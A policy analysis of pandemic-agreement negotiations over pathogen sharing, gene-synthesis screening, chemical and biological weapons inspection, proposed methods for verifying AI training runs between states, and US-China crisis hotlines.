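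Postponing the annex saved the agreement but delayed its effects. According to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas, governments can sign the agreement only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 ratifications. Companies are not bound by the 20% target until then.

### The dispute over the annex

The Assembly wanted the annex by May 2026, but the sixth round of talks broke off in March without a deal. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *IGWG6 suspended, EU and other developed countries refused to accept equitable PABS*, blames the EU and its allies, though he writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports the developing countries' position. In May the Assembly gave negotiators another year.

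Negotiators had still not reached an agreement after the ninth round in November 2026, though Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported substantial progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). They plan further rounds from January to March 2027, and the annex is due at the Assembly that May.

The African countries and the EU have each proposed a model, which Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation:

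| | African group's "federated" model | EU's "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and raw data | National and regional institutions, under the supplying country's control | Existing laboratories and databases, under shared rules |
| How users get access | Through these institutions, after accepting binding terms | By several routes, some easier than others |
| When users owe benefits | From the start | Depends on the user, the purpose and later commercial use |

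In *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, Cullinan (2026) writes that the EU opposes standard contracts. Buder gives a more precise account, in which both models include legally binding contracts but the two sides disagree about how early a user must sign one and how much of its wording the annex should fix. The EU fears that full obligations from the first stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and encourage users to get their data elsewhere, while the African group fears that a company will have no reason to sign once it has a product to sell.

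Indonesia, Brazil, India and China belong to the Group for Equity, a 33-country alliance that largely sides with the African group. In December 2025 the two groups, with a few other countries, asked for negotiations on standard contracts. Together they represented more than 80 countries and about 75% of the world's population, according to *Developing countries call for standard PABS contracts under Pandemic Agreement* (Shashikant and de Vito, 2025). These countries also want companies to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license their products to other manufacturers.

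Indonesia remains one of the group's most outspoken members. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised the demand for contracts as a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied for the group in September 2026 that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

Brazil supports benefit sharing, but its president also joined WHO's director-general in urging governments on both sides to complete the annex, in WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026). Brazil already has a benefit-sharing law, and its public investment in drug production gives it a stronger bargaining position than most suppliers of samples, according to *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations*.

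India's and China's positions are harder to determine because they are mostly visible through the groups the two countries belong to. Nepal, speaking for WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India, supported legally binding contracts. But India and China have large vaccine industries, so a strict annex could require their companies to give up the same share of their output as Pfizer. That gives both governments a reason to accept more flexible terms than the African group wants.

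#### Lesser outbreaks and early warning

The 20% target would apply only in a pandemic emergency, and most outbreaks never become one. By 13 September 2026, an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola, had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. There was no licensed vaccine for the virus, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). A country in that position would want help long before the disease reached Europe.

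Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that cause such outbreaks without promising products in return. One delegate from a developing country said their side could not accept a duty to share without benefits at an early stage.

Many countries, especially developed ones, also want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The EU worries that a government might find one and not report it because nobody is yet at risk. Others want to assess the risk first, since a virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate danger. Once people are infecting each other, however, delay is very harmful. If cases double every five days, an outbreak grows 64-fold in a month.

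### When a sequence is enough

Indonesia's leverage in 2007 depended on physical virus samples. But anyone can email a virus's genetic sequence, which is a string of letters (about 13,500 for influenza). A laboratory can order matching DNA from a company and use it to make part or, in some cases, all of the virus. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after the sequence became public, without a sample from China. In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz (2025) calls access to sequence data central to the timely development and mass production of vaccines.

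Scientists still need samples of live virus to check whether a vaccine or drug works against it, and a genetic sequence does not reliably show how severe a disease will be. But a country that withholds samples after someone has published the sequence can only slow developers down, not stop them.

A country may not be able to withhold samples for long. In 2016 Brazil's benefit-sharing laws delayed foreign access to Zika samples. The virus then spread to Puerto Rico, where American government researchers could collect their own, as *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts. A country therefore has the least control over a pathogen during a pandemic, when the pathogen is widespread. Its bargaining power is greatest in the first days or weeks, when withholding samples also does the most harm.

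Under the 2011 flu framework, a company signs a contract to receive physical material, so a company that works only from a published sequence may owe nothing. Both models for the new annex are meant to close this gap. They would attach a permanent identifier to each sample and to any sequence made from it, and users would have to accept binding terms before receiving data.

An identifier can show where a sequence came from, but Buder notes that it does not by itself create a legal obligation. It also cannot stop someone from copying the sequence into another file. South Centre's *Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS)* (2026), a statement by a research organisation of developing countries, recommends that governments share materials and sequences primarily through the new system. This would help, but a French hospital could still sequence the virus from a sick traveller and publish the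 result.

A subscription would be more robust than tracing each sequence. Large makers of vaccines and tests would all pay to belong to the system and promise a share of their pandemic output, regardless of which sequences their scientists had used. The annual contributions under the flu framework already work somewhat like this. If sequences are free elsewhere, governments would probably have to give their companies a reason to join, for example by making membership a condition of public research grants or vaccine orders. The EU could impose such a condition on its own purchases.

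### Open data and dangerous experiments

Genetic data are dual-use too. In 2011 a Dutch team led by Ron Fouchier altered an Indonesian strain of H5N1 until it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked for key details to be withheld, then accepted a revised paper, which came out in 2012. Supporters of publication argued that surveillance laboratories needed to know which mutations to look for, while opponents feared that an attacker could use the same information to make a transmissible virus.

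Skilled researchers can build a virus from its sequence. Canadian researchers reported in 2018 that they had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox, using DNA ordered from a company.

The Pandemic Agreement leaves this problem largely to national law. Article 12 requires the sharing system to be consistent with existing rules on biosafety, biosecurity and the export of pathogens but adds no new ones, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

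Developing countries want people who download virus sequences to register, mainly to enforce benefit sharing. Registration could also improve security by recording who downloaded what, but it would do little about the many dangerous sequences that are already public. Strict controls would slow down researchers trying to stop an outbreak. It therefore makes more sense to share sequences from natural outbreaks quickly and reserve tighter controls for experimental results that show how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

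#### Are the rules on DNA orders compatible?

Another safeguard, gene-synthesis screening, applies when someone tries to turn a sequence back into a virus. Companies that make DNA compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for placing it.

The rules differ mainly in legal force:

- **United States:** a 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. It did not bind companies selling to other customers. In May 2025 Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one.
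- **United Kingdom:** guidance from October 2024 asks companies and their customers to screen, but is voluntary.
- **European Union:** the Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would place a legal duty on sellers.
- **China:** the 2021 Biosecurity Law requires buyers to register certain controlled biological agents and equipment, but does not spell out a duty to screen every DNA order.

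A company could follow all of these rules at once by adopting the strictest. Several large companies, including China's GenScript and BGI, already screen voluntarily through an international industry consortium. But a customer refused by one company can still look for another that does not check.

Differences in technical detail can also create gaps. The 2024 American framework first applied to orders of at least 200 genetic letters and planned to lower the limit to 50, which would make it harder to avoid screening by splitting a gene into short pieces. Gaps can remain when companies in different countries screen orders separately, because each company may see only part of a gene.

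Closing these gaps would require much less from emerging powers than the pandemic annex does. China would not have to give up samples or vaccines, and its largest suppliers already do much of what would be required. Governments could agree on a minimum length, a shared list of dangerous sequences and a way for companies to warn each other about refused customers. The list would need protection because it could also help an attacker.

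## Inspection: chemical weapons, biological weapons and AI

Governments could agree on common rules for screening DNA orders, but a British official would still not know whether a supplier in another country followed them. The same is true of promises not to make nerve gas, or not to train an AI model above an agreed size. Verification is any way for one party to check that another keeps its commitments. Governments often resist it even when they have nothing illegal to hide, because foreign inspectors may learn far more than they came to check.

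### When inspectors learn too much

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Their instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so they needed some on-site inspections. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspectors.

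More visits would have reassured Washington, but they would also have given its spies more opportunities. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this trade-off between transparency and security the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one government might arm in secret while another monitors it. An agreement between them works only if the monitoring government is likely enough to detect cheating, and what it learns doesn't give it such a military advantage that it would rather break the agreement itself.

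Some invented numbers show how these conditions can conflict. Suppose a year of secret work costs a government 2 and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 100, for an expected gain of 8. The government loses a reward of 20 if the other side detects the work or the weapon appears. If satellites and spies would detect the work 20% of the time, the chance of losing the reward is 10% plus a fifth of the remaining 90%, or 28%. The expected loss is then 5.6, which is less than the expected gain, so the government cheats. If inspectors raise the detection rate to 40%, the expected loss rises to 9.2, and the government does better by complying. The break-even detection rate is one in three.

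But the inspectors also see air defences and command posts. Suppose that inspections thorough enough to detect 30% of violations would also reveal enough to make a surprise attack worthwhile. No level of inspection would then work, because the host would cheat at any detection rate below a third and the inspecting side would attack at any rate above 30%. If the host could hide its air defences without hiding the forbidden work, the rate at which an attack becomes worthwhile might rise to 50%, and a deal would become possible.

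Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. In their account, it was not hiding weapons but feared the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments therefore never became confident that Iraq had disarmed, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because they might expose its own weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships, which their spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

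Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block an agreement only because the other side refuses inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. That seems too simple, since opponents can always ask for more certainty. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but Daley explains that opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity and hide the work. Seismologists could estimate the chance of missing a test, but politicians had to decide how much of that risk to accept.

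### Telling weapons from ordinary technology

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* explains the differences with two variables. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors need closer access. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If both use it widely, inspectors who come to check one weapon may also learn about many other weapons and commercial products.

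They classify 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. The table shows the categories of several of these technologies and what governments agreed to.

| | Military use is easy to recognise | Military use is hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few other uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections |
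| **Many other uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970 and cyber weapons: hardly any agreements, and none with inspections |

Missiles became easier to control. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States could now tell them apart from above, so it dropped its demand for inspections.

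Arms control for satellites became harder because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. Inspections might have helped, but by 1984 the Reagan administration thought they would expose secrets that were too valuable to reveal.

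The weak point of this scheme is that it does not explain why governments accepted inspectors for chemical weapons but not for biological ones. Vaynman and Volpe give the two fields the same scores, with weapons that are hard to recognise, few military uses and many civilian ones. They explain the difference by what each industry had to lose, which the scores do not capture.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

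The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. All of them must destroy any chemical weapons they have and accept the same inspections, so there is no equivalent of the five recognised nuclear powers. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for student delegates, lists its four procedures:

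- **Declarations:** members report any weapons, former weapons plants and industrial sites that handle certain chemicals, and the OPCW assesses the reports.
- **Routine inspections:** inspectors visit declared military and industrial sites to check that the reports are accurate.
- **Challenge inspections:** a member that suspects another of cheating can ask for an inspection.
- **Investigations of alleged use:** inspectors look into reports that someone has used a chemical weapon.

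The convention sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists. The strictest includes sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use. The loosest includes phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War but which factories now use to make plastics. A plastics company therefore has to report its phosgene and admit inspectors, but it can keep using the chemical.

Challenge inspections are meant to find what states have not declared. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues note in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that an inspection can start within 12 hours of notification and that the accused state cannot refuse it. The host may protect unrelated secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment, switching off computers or letting the inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of searching them all. In the numerical example above, the host uses managed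 access to raise the danger point from 30% to 50%.

Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets, but less than one might expect. Vaynman and Volpe explain that by the 1990s the industry was mature and already heavily regulated at home, so a competitor would have learned little from an inspector's visit. Military officials saw benefits and few risks in inspections, and governments persuaded the companies to accept them.

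#### India and China

India is the best evidence that the convention changed what an emerging power did. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly promised never to develop or acquire chemical weapons, and India had long given the impression that it had none. In June 1997, as a new member of the convention, it declared a stockpile of 1,044 tonnes, nearly all of it mustard agent. It finished destroying the stockpile under OPCW supervision in March 2009.

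The Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States and Russia to destroy their stockpiles, which were many times larger than India's, so India did not face the unequal terms it had rejected in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India missed the original 2007 deadline but finished within its extension. Russia took until 2017 and the United States until 2023, 11 years after the last date the convention allowed. Equal treatment was probably not India's only reason for joining. Since 2000 the convention has barred members from trading some industrial chemicals with countries outside it, which would have hurt India's large chemical industry if India had not joined.

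China has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, has declared its former weapons plants and accepts routine inspections of its chemical industry, the world's largest. It also benefits directly from the convention, which obliges Japan to pay for destroying the hundreds of thousands of chemical munitions that Japanese troops abandoned in China at the end of the Second World War. That work has repeatedly missed its deadlines.

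Western governments obtained this partly by opening their own plants to inspectors. But the US Congress weakened the principle of equal duties in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors from taking samples out of the country. A Chinese or Indian official could reasonably ask for the same privileges.

#### The inspection nobody has requested

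In almost three decades, no member has requested a challenge inspection. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) adds that nobody has formally requested an investigation of alleged use either. Governments have instead asked for special missions, for example to Syria, Ukraine, Malaysia and Britain. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reminds member states that only they, and not the organisation's staff, can start an investigation.

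Members have not requested challenge inspections even when they doubted one another's compliance. In recent years the United States has said that it cannot certify China's compliance, citing research on drugs and toxins with possible military uses, yet it has not asked for an inspection. A government that asked for one would have to reveal something about its intelligence. If the inspectors found nothing, it would be embarrassed, and the accused country might demand an inspection in return. The possibility of a challenge may still deter cheating, but this effect is probably weakening because nobody has requested an inspection since 1997.

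The OPCW keeps its inspectors trained for challenge inspections, but many members have not made the practical arrangements for one. By the end of May 2025, 51 had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies. These are small failings, but they could delay an inspection that depends on surprise.

Syria shows what can happen when inspectors depend on a government's own declarations. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. For years afterwards, inspectors reported gaps in its declaration that Bashar al-Assad's government would not explain. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let them search. OPCW (2026) describes a visit in January 2026 to a military base with undeclared items, some of which could count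 as chemical weapons. In May inspectors reported dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW had been right to doubt the declaration, but could prove this only after the government changed.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons. Negotiators left inspections out because the Soviet Union would not have accepted them. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, which it thought had little military value. According to Vaynman and Volpe, it therefore assumed that Moscow had little reason to cheat. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, and the outside world learned its scale only from defectors.

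Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have two weak substitutes for inspection. Since 1987 they have exchanged voluntary annual reports on their laboratories and outbreaks, though many never send one. They can also complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Russia tried this in 2022, alleging that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine were working on weapons. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the council's other ten members, including India and Brazil, abstained.

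#### The draft protocol

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added some of the verification measures used for chemical weapons. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen sites and investigated suspected violations.

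The United States rejected the draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001, though its European allies wanted to go ahead. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheater but would expose biodefence work and company secrets. The criticism was partly fair. As Daley points out, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A plant could also clean its fermenters before inspectors arrived. But the same argument would rule out almost any inspection of biology, and the United States proposed no comparable alternative.

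American biotechnology companies strongly opposed inspections. Unlike the chemical industry, they were making rapid discoveries, and an inspector might have seen an unpatented process worth billions. AI companies today are much more like these firms than like the chemical manufacturers of the 1990s.

#### The dispute over technology

India and many other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, along with China, an observer, had a different complaint, about export controls. Article X of the convention promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Yet since 1985 the Australia Group, made up mainly of Western supplier states, has coordinated controls on exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Non-aligned governments argued that a country that accepted inspections should be as free as any other to buy fermenters. Western governments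 replied that Article III forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and that they use export controls to comply.

Each side has reason to distrust the other. In 1992 the Australia Group's members promised to review their export controls, with the aim of removing them for countries that complied with the chemical convention, but the group still operates. The Soviet case shows that membership of the biological convention proves little about a buyer. An inspectorate could have eased the dispute by giving exporters a better reason to trust buyers, so when the United States rejected one, it also removed the most obvious basis for a deal.

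India has since joined the Australia Group, in 2018, and now helps set the controls it used to criticise, though it still supports freer exchange under Article X. China remains outside the group and still campaigns against restrictions it considers excessive. India may now accept terms that China would refuse, so the idea of a single "non-aligned position" is less useful to a Western negotiator than it was in 2001.

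In December 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, with verification, scientific advice and international cooperation on the agenda. They hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025 and made the next review conference, due by 2027, the final deadline. In December 2024 they failed to agree even on two modest bodies, one to review new science and one to promote cooperation. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. The convention still had no standing verification system when Daley wrote in August 2026.

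Donald Trump reopened the question of verification in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. AI could help by comparing purchases, publications and satellite images for signs of secret work. But a system good enough to find a weapons programme in such data could also reveal a company's unreleased products. The United States raised the risk to commercial secrets as one of its objections to a draft verification protocol in 2001.

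### Four ways to check AI training

Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail for the same reasons as controls on anti-satellite weapons. Military and civilian systems look alike from outside, and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess. But violations of such rules come to light only after the damage is done, so the rules are poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe.

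Their argument applies less to an agreement on large training runs. If the limit covered every run above a certain size, inspectors would only have to measure the computation, without deciding whether a model was military or civilian. The risk to secrets would remain. Training a frontier model also takes a large industrial site, which is easier to find than a fermenter.

Daley considers a hypothetical agreement of this kind, in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a threshold and let each other monitor it. They could still build whatever they liked, but neither would be taken by surprise. Daley accepts that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to join. Governments could check compliance with such an agreement in four ways.

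#### Counting chips

A register would list every advanced AI chip, its owner and its location. It could show the largest training run a country could carry out. It would also reveal how much computing power the country could mobilise in a crisis and where it was short.

A register of AI chips is the method closest to practical use in 2026. A few companies make the chips and already keep sales records, and the United States collects information about foreign buyers through export licensing. But nobody collects the same information about American data centres for Beijing or Brasília. A register would also miss smuggled chips, and Washington would have to trust China's figures for Huawei's output.

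Even a register with small errors could omit enough chips to train a frontier model. If a country had 1 million chips and the register was accurate to within 3%, as many as 30,000 could be missing, the same number as in the earlier compute-threshold example.

#### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could check that the declared chips were present and see how they were connected, which matters because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly to train one large model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that inspectors could also learn about the hardware's weaknesses and the site's security systems. They might even discover any use of the building by an intelligence agency.

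Inspectors can do part of their work by satellite, without entering a site. If each chip and its cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, 30,000 chips would need about 42 megawatts, as much as some 35,000 American homes. A developer could spread the chips over ten smaller sites, each drawing about 4 megawatts, but would then have to train the model over slower long-distance links.

Inspectors could start visiting data centres soon, using the seals, cameras and managed access they already use elsewhere. Visits would have to be frequent. If a secret training run took three months, one surprise visit a year would have only a one in four chance of falling during it, while with monthly visits at least one always would. Even then, an inspector could not tell by looking at a rack of chips whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

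#### Checking workload records

To check how much computation a training run used and whether it stayed below the declared amount, inspectors need records of what the chips have been doing. Data-centre operators keep such logs for billing and repairs. The logs could also reveal how a company trains its models, how often it runs experiments and how reliable its chips are.

An operator could falsify its logs, so researchers are working on ways to test them. In one method, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training. An inspector then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training in each and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. If 2% of the intervals were falsified, checking 100 at random would uncover the fraud about 87% of the time. But the inspector needs access to the model and its training data, which developers most want to protect.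 The method would also not help with undeclared chips.

In 2026 ordinary logs are available, but methods for proving to a hostile government that they are accurate are still experimental. Daley reports that recent research has measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks. Nobody has shown that the same protection would work across a whole agreement against a state trying to defeat it.

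#### Hardware that shows tampering

The most ambitious proposal would build record-keeping into the hardware. A chip, or a sealed device attached to it, would measure the chip's use and sign each report with a secret key. Anyone who opened the hardware to change the reports would leave visible damage or destroy the key. With suitable cryptography, the hardware could confirm that a run stayed under the limit without disclosing anything about the model.

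In principle this method reveals the least of the four, but an analyst could still tell from a long series of reports when a laboratory was preparing a new model, especially by combining them with satellite images and job advertisements. Beijing would also suspect an American-made device of containing a hidden switch or a way to spy, and Washington would suspect a Chinese-made one of reporting whatever Beijing wanted. Some designs would work separately from the AI chip, so neither country would have to disclose how its chips are made.

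This hardware is also the furthest from use. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues called verification of computing use "nascent" and recommended backing it up with spot checks of chip shipments. Sixteen months later, Daley still considered it conjecture that such systems could separate evidence of compliance from other secrets when a determined state was involved.

#### Why better monitoring may not be enough

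Better technology could make agreement harder. Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain. The rival's hawks then demand closer inspection, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. AI strengthens both the demand for inspection and the fear of spying, because it can find more violations and more secrets in the same data. A government must also assume that its rival will store today's reports and analyse them with much better systems in a few years.

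Daley's remedies are sensible but incomplete. Monitoring systems should let the inspected country see what data they collected and kept. Trusted experts should test possible ways of cheating before negotiations begin, so that opponents cannot raise a new one each time a deal is near. Detection must also be fast, because it is too late to stop a forbidden training run once the developer has finished and copied the model.

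A treaty between two countries would also leave out many of the places where training could happen. The US government has provisionally agreed to let the UAE import enough chips for a company to train a frontier model there without using any in America or China. The UAE, India and Brazil would therefore have to admit inspectors too. They have good reason to demand that the strongest countries accept the same inspections, which is what India got in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

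### Where rivals could work together now

Governments can begin research on how to inspect data centres without opening any to inspection. Bucknall and 21 co-authors examined which kinds of AI safety research rivals could share at the least risk. They considered four dangers: that joint work would make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

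They judged two areas to be less risky than the others. One is research on verification methods. A technique that measures how much computation a run used does not make the model better, and both sides are more likely to trust a method they developed together. The two sides could publish the software and pay outsiders to find back doors. The other area is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or standards for protecting a model's weights. These consist mostly of what both sides already know.

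Shared infrastructure is riskier because a rival could use the same computers to build dangerous systems. Joint testing can also give away useful techniques. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, so a method for bringing out a model's most dangerous abilities may also help make it more capable. A test of hacking ability could expose weaknesses in a country's own networks. Testing whether models produce false or biased statements would be safer but would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

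The study compares only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits, so it cannot show that the safest subjects are the most useful. Nearly all its authors work at Western institutions, and a Chinese security official might draw up a different list of secrets. The low risk also applies only to developing a verification method, and using it in a working data centre brings back the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

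Still, past technical cooperation on nuclear weapons is encouraging. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union how its basic locks against unauthorised nuclear launches worked, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Later in the Cold War the two countries measured each other's nuclear tests in a joint experiment, which helped them agree on how to verify limits on testing. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments adopted the test-ban treaty of 1996. Governments can start similar work on AI before they agree on any limits, but AI is developing too fast for them to spend twenty years on it.

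## Warning channels between the United States and China

Governments may need years to agree on how to inspect each other's data centres. They can much sooner set up an incident channel, a line for warning each other of dangerous events, because neither side has to admit inspectors or limit what its companies build. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create one for AI. Installing the line is easier than getting officials to answer it. In 2001 and 2023, American officials had ways to call Beijing during a crisis but could not get anyone in authority to talk to them.

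### What a crisis channel needs

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the US government took about 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Nikita Khrushchev proposing a way to end the crisis. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his coded reports home through a commercial telegraph company, which collected them by bicycle. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August.

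The hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters rather than telephones. Each leader wrote in his own language and the other side translated, which gave both leaders time to think and left a written record. Operators staffed the terminals around the clock and exchanged test messages every hour.

A crisis channel needs a trigger, so that officials know which events to report. It also needs named recipients, a time limit, someone with the authority to answer, and a reason to answer honestly. The US-Soviet hotline had recipients and authority from the start, because operators passed each message straight to the head of government. It had no trigger or time limit until 1971, when the two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war.

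Governments told the truth more readily when the other side could check their claims. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the ship only to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet and would soon have seen what the aircraft did, so Johnson had little to gain by lying. By contrast, the Soviet government kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later.

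### The calls that China did not take

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island, and the Chinese pilot died. The 24 Americans made an emergency landing on Hainan, where Chinese forces held them for 11 days. For hours after the collision, American officials called their Chinese contacts but could not reach anyone who would discuss the crew, even though the two presidents had had a direct line since 1998. Chinese leaders were probably still working out what had happened, and officials below them had no authority to speak first.

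The second failure was deliberate. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day. China refused, and said several days later that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

Chinese officials and scholars have long objected to hotlines more generally, arguing that they make the United States more willing to take risks, as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver to speed. An American commander who knows that someone can explain an accident by telephone may fly closer to the Chinese coast. They say American ships and aircraft should stay away, and that uncertainty about how China would react helps to keep them there.

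The objection is logically sound. Suppose American aircraft fly 100 missions a year near China, each mission has a 0.1% chance of an accident, and one accident in ten leads to fighting. The yearly risk of fighting is then about 1%. A hotline that halves the chance that an accident leads to fighting cuts the yearly risk to about 0.5%. But if Washington feels safer and flies 250 missions, the risk rises to about 1.25%, and China would have been better off without the hotline.

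There is little sign that American commanders behave this way. The surveillance flights continued after 2001 and after Beijing refused Austin's call. Refusing to talk therefore did not stop the flights, and it removed a way to control the next accident.

For AI, the corresponding worry would be that a hotline makes Washington more relaxed about risky models. Before the September talks, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, according to ThePrint. Beijing still agreed to the AI channel, perhaps because a company's runaway software, unlike a surveillance flight, is something neither government wants.

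### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to AI talks in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

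The two sides also wanted different things from the Geneva meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated the talks rather like earlier climate talks, as a way to steady the whole relationship. The United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing security risks. A Chinese diplomat could therefore count the meeting as a success because it took place, while an American expert would have looked for technical results. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, judged the outcomes modest.

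In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration had adopted a similar rule for itself a month earlier. China had resisted making a public declaration, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, and had reportedly been reluctant for months to discuss nuclear arms at all.

The statement covers only the final decision. An AI system could still analyse radar signals and wrongly tell a president that missiles will land in ten minutes. If the president then ordered a launch, a human would have made the decision, as the statement requires. The two governments also did not agree on a way to check each other's command systems. Still, the statement was more than the Geneva talks had produced. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, written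 before the 2026 talks began, describes it as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI up to then.

The second round of talks never took place. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese account, says the dialogue stalled after Donald Trump returned to office in early 2025. Asia Society mainly blames how Washington had staffed the channel.

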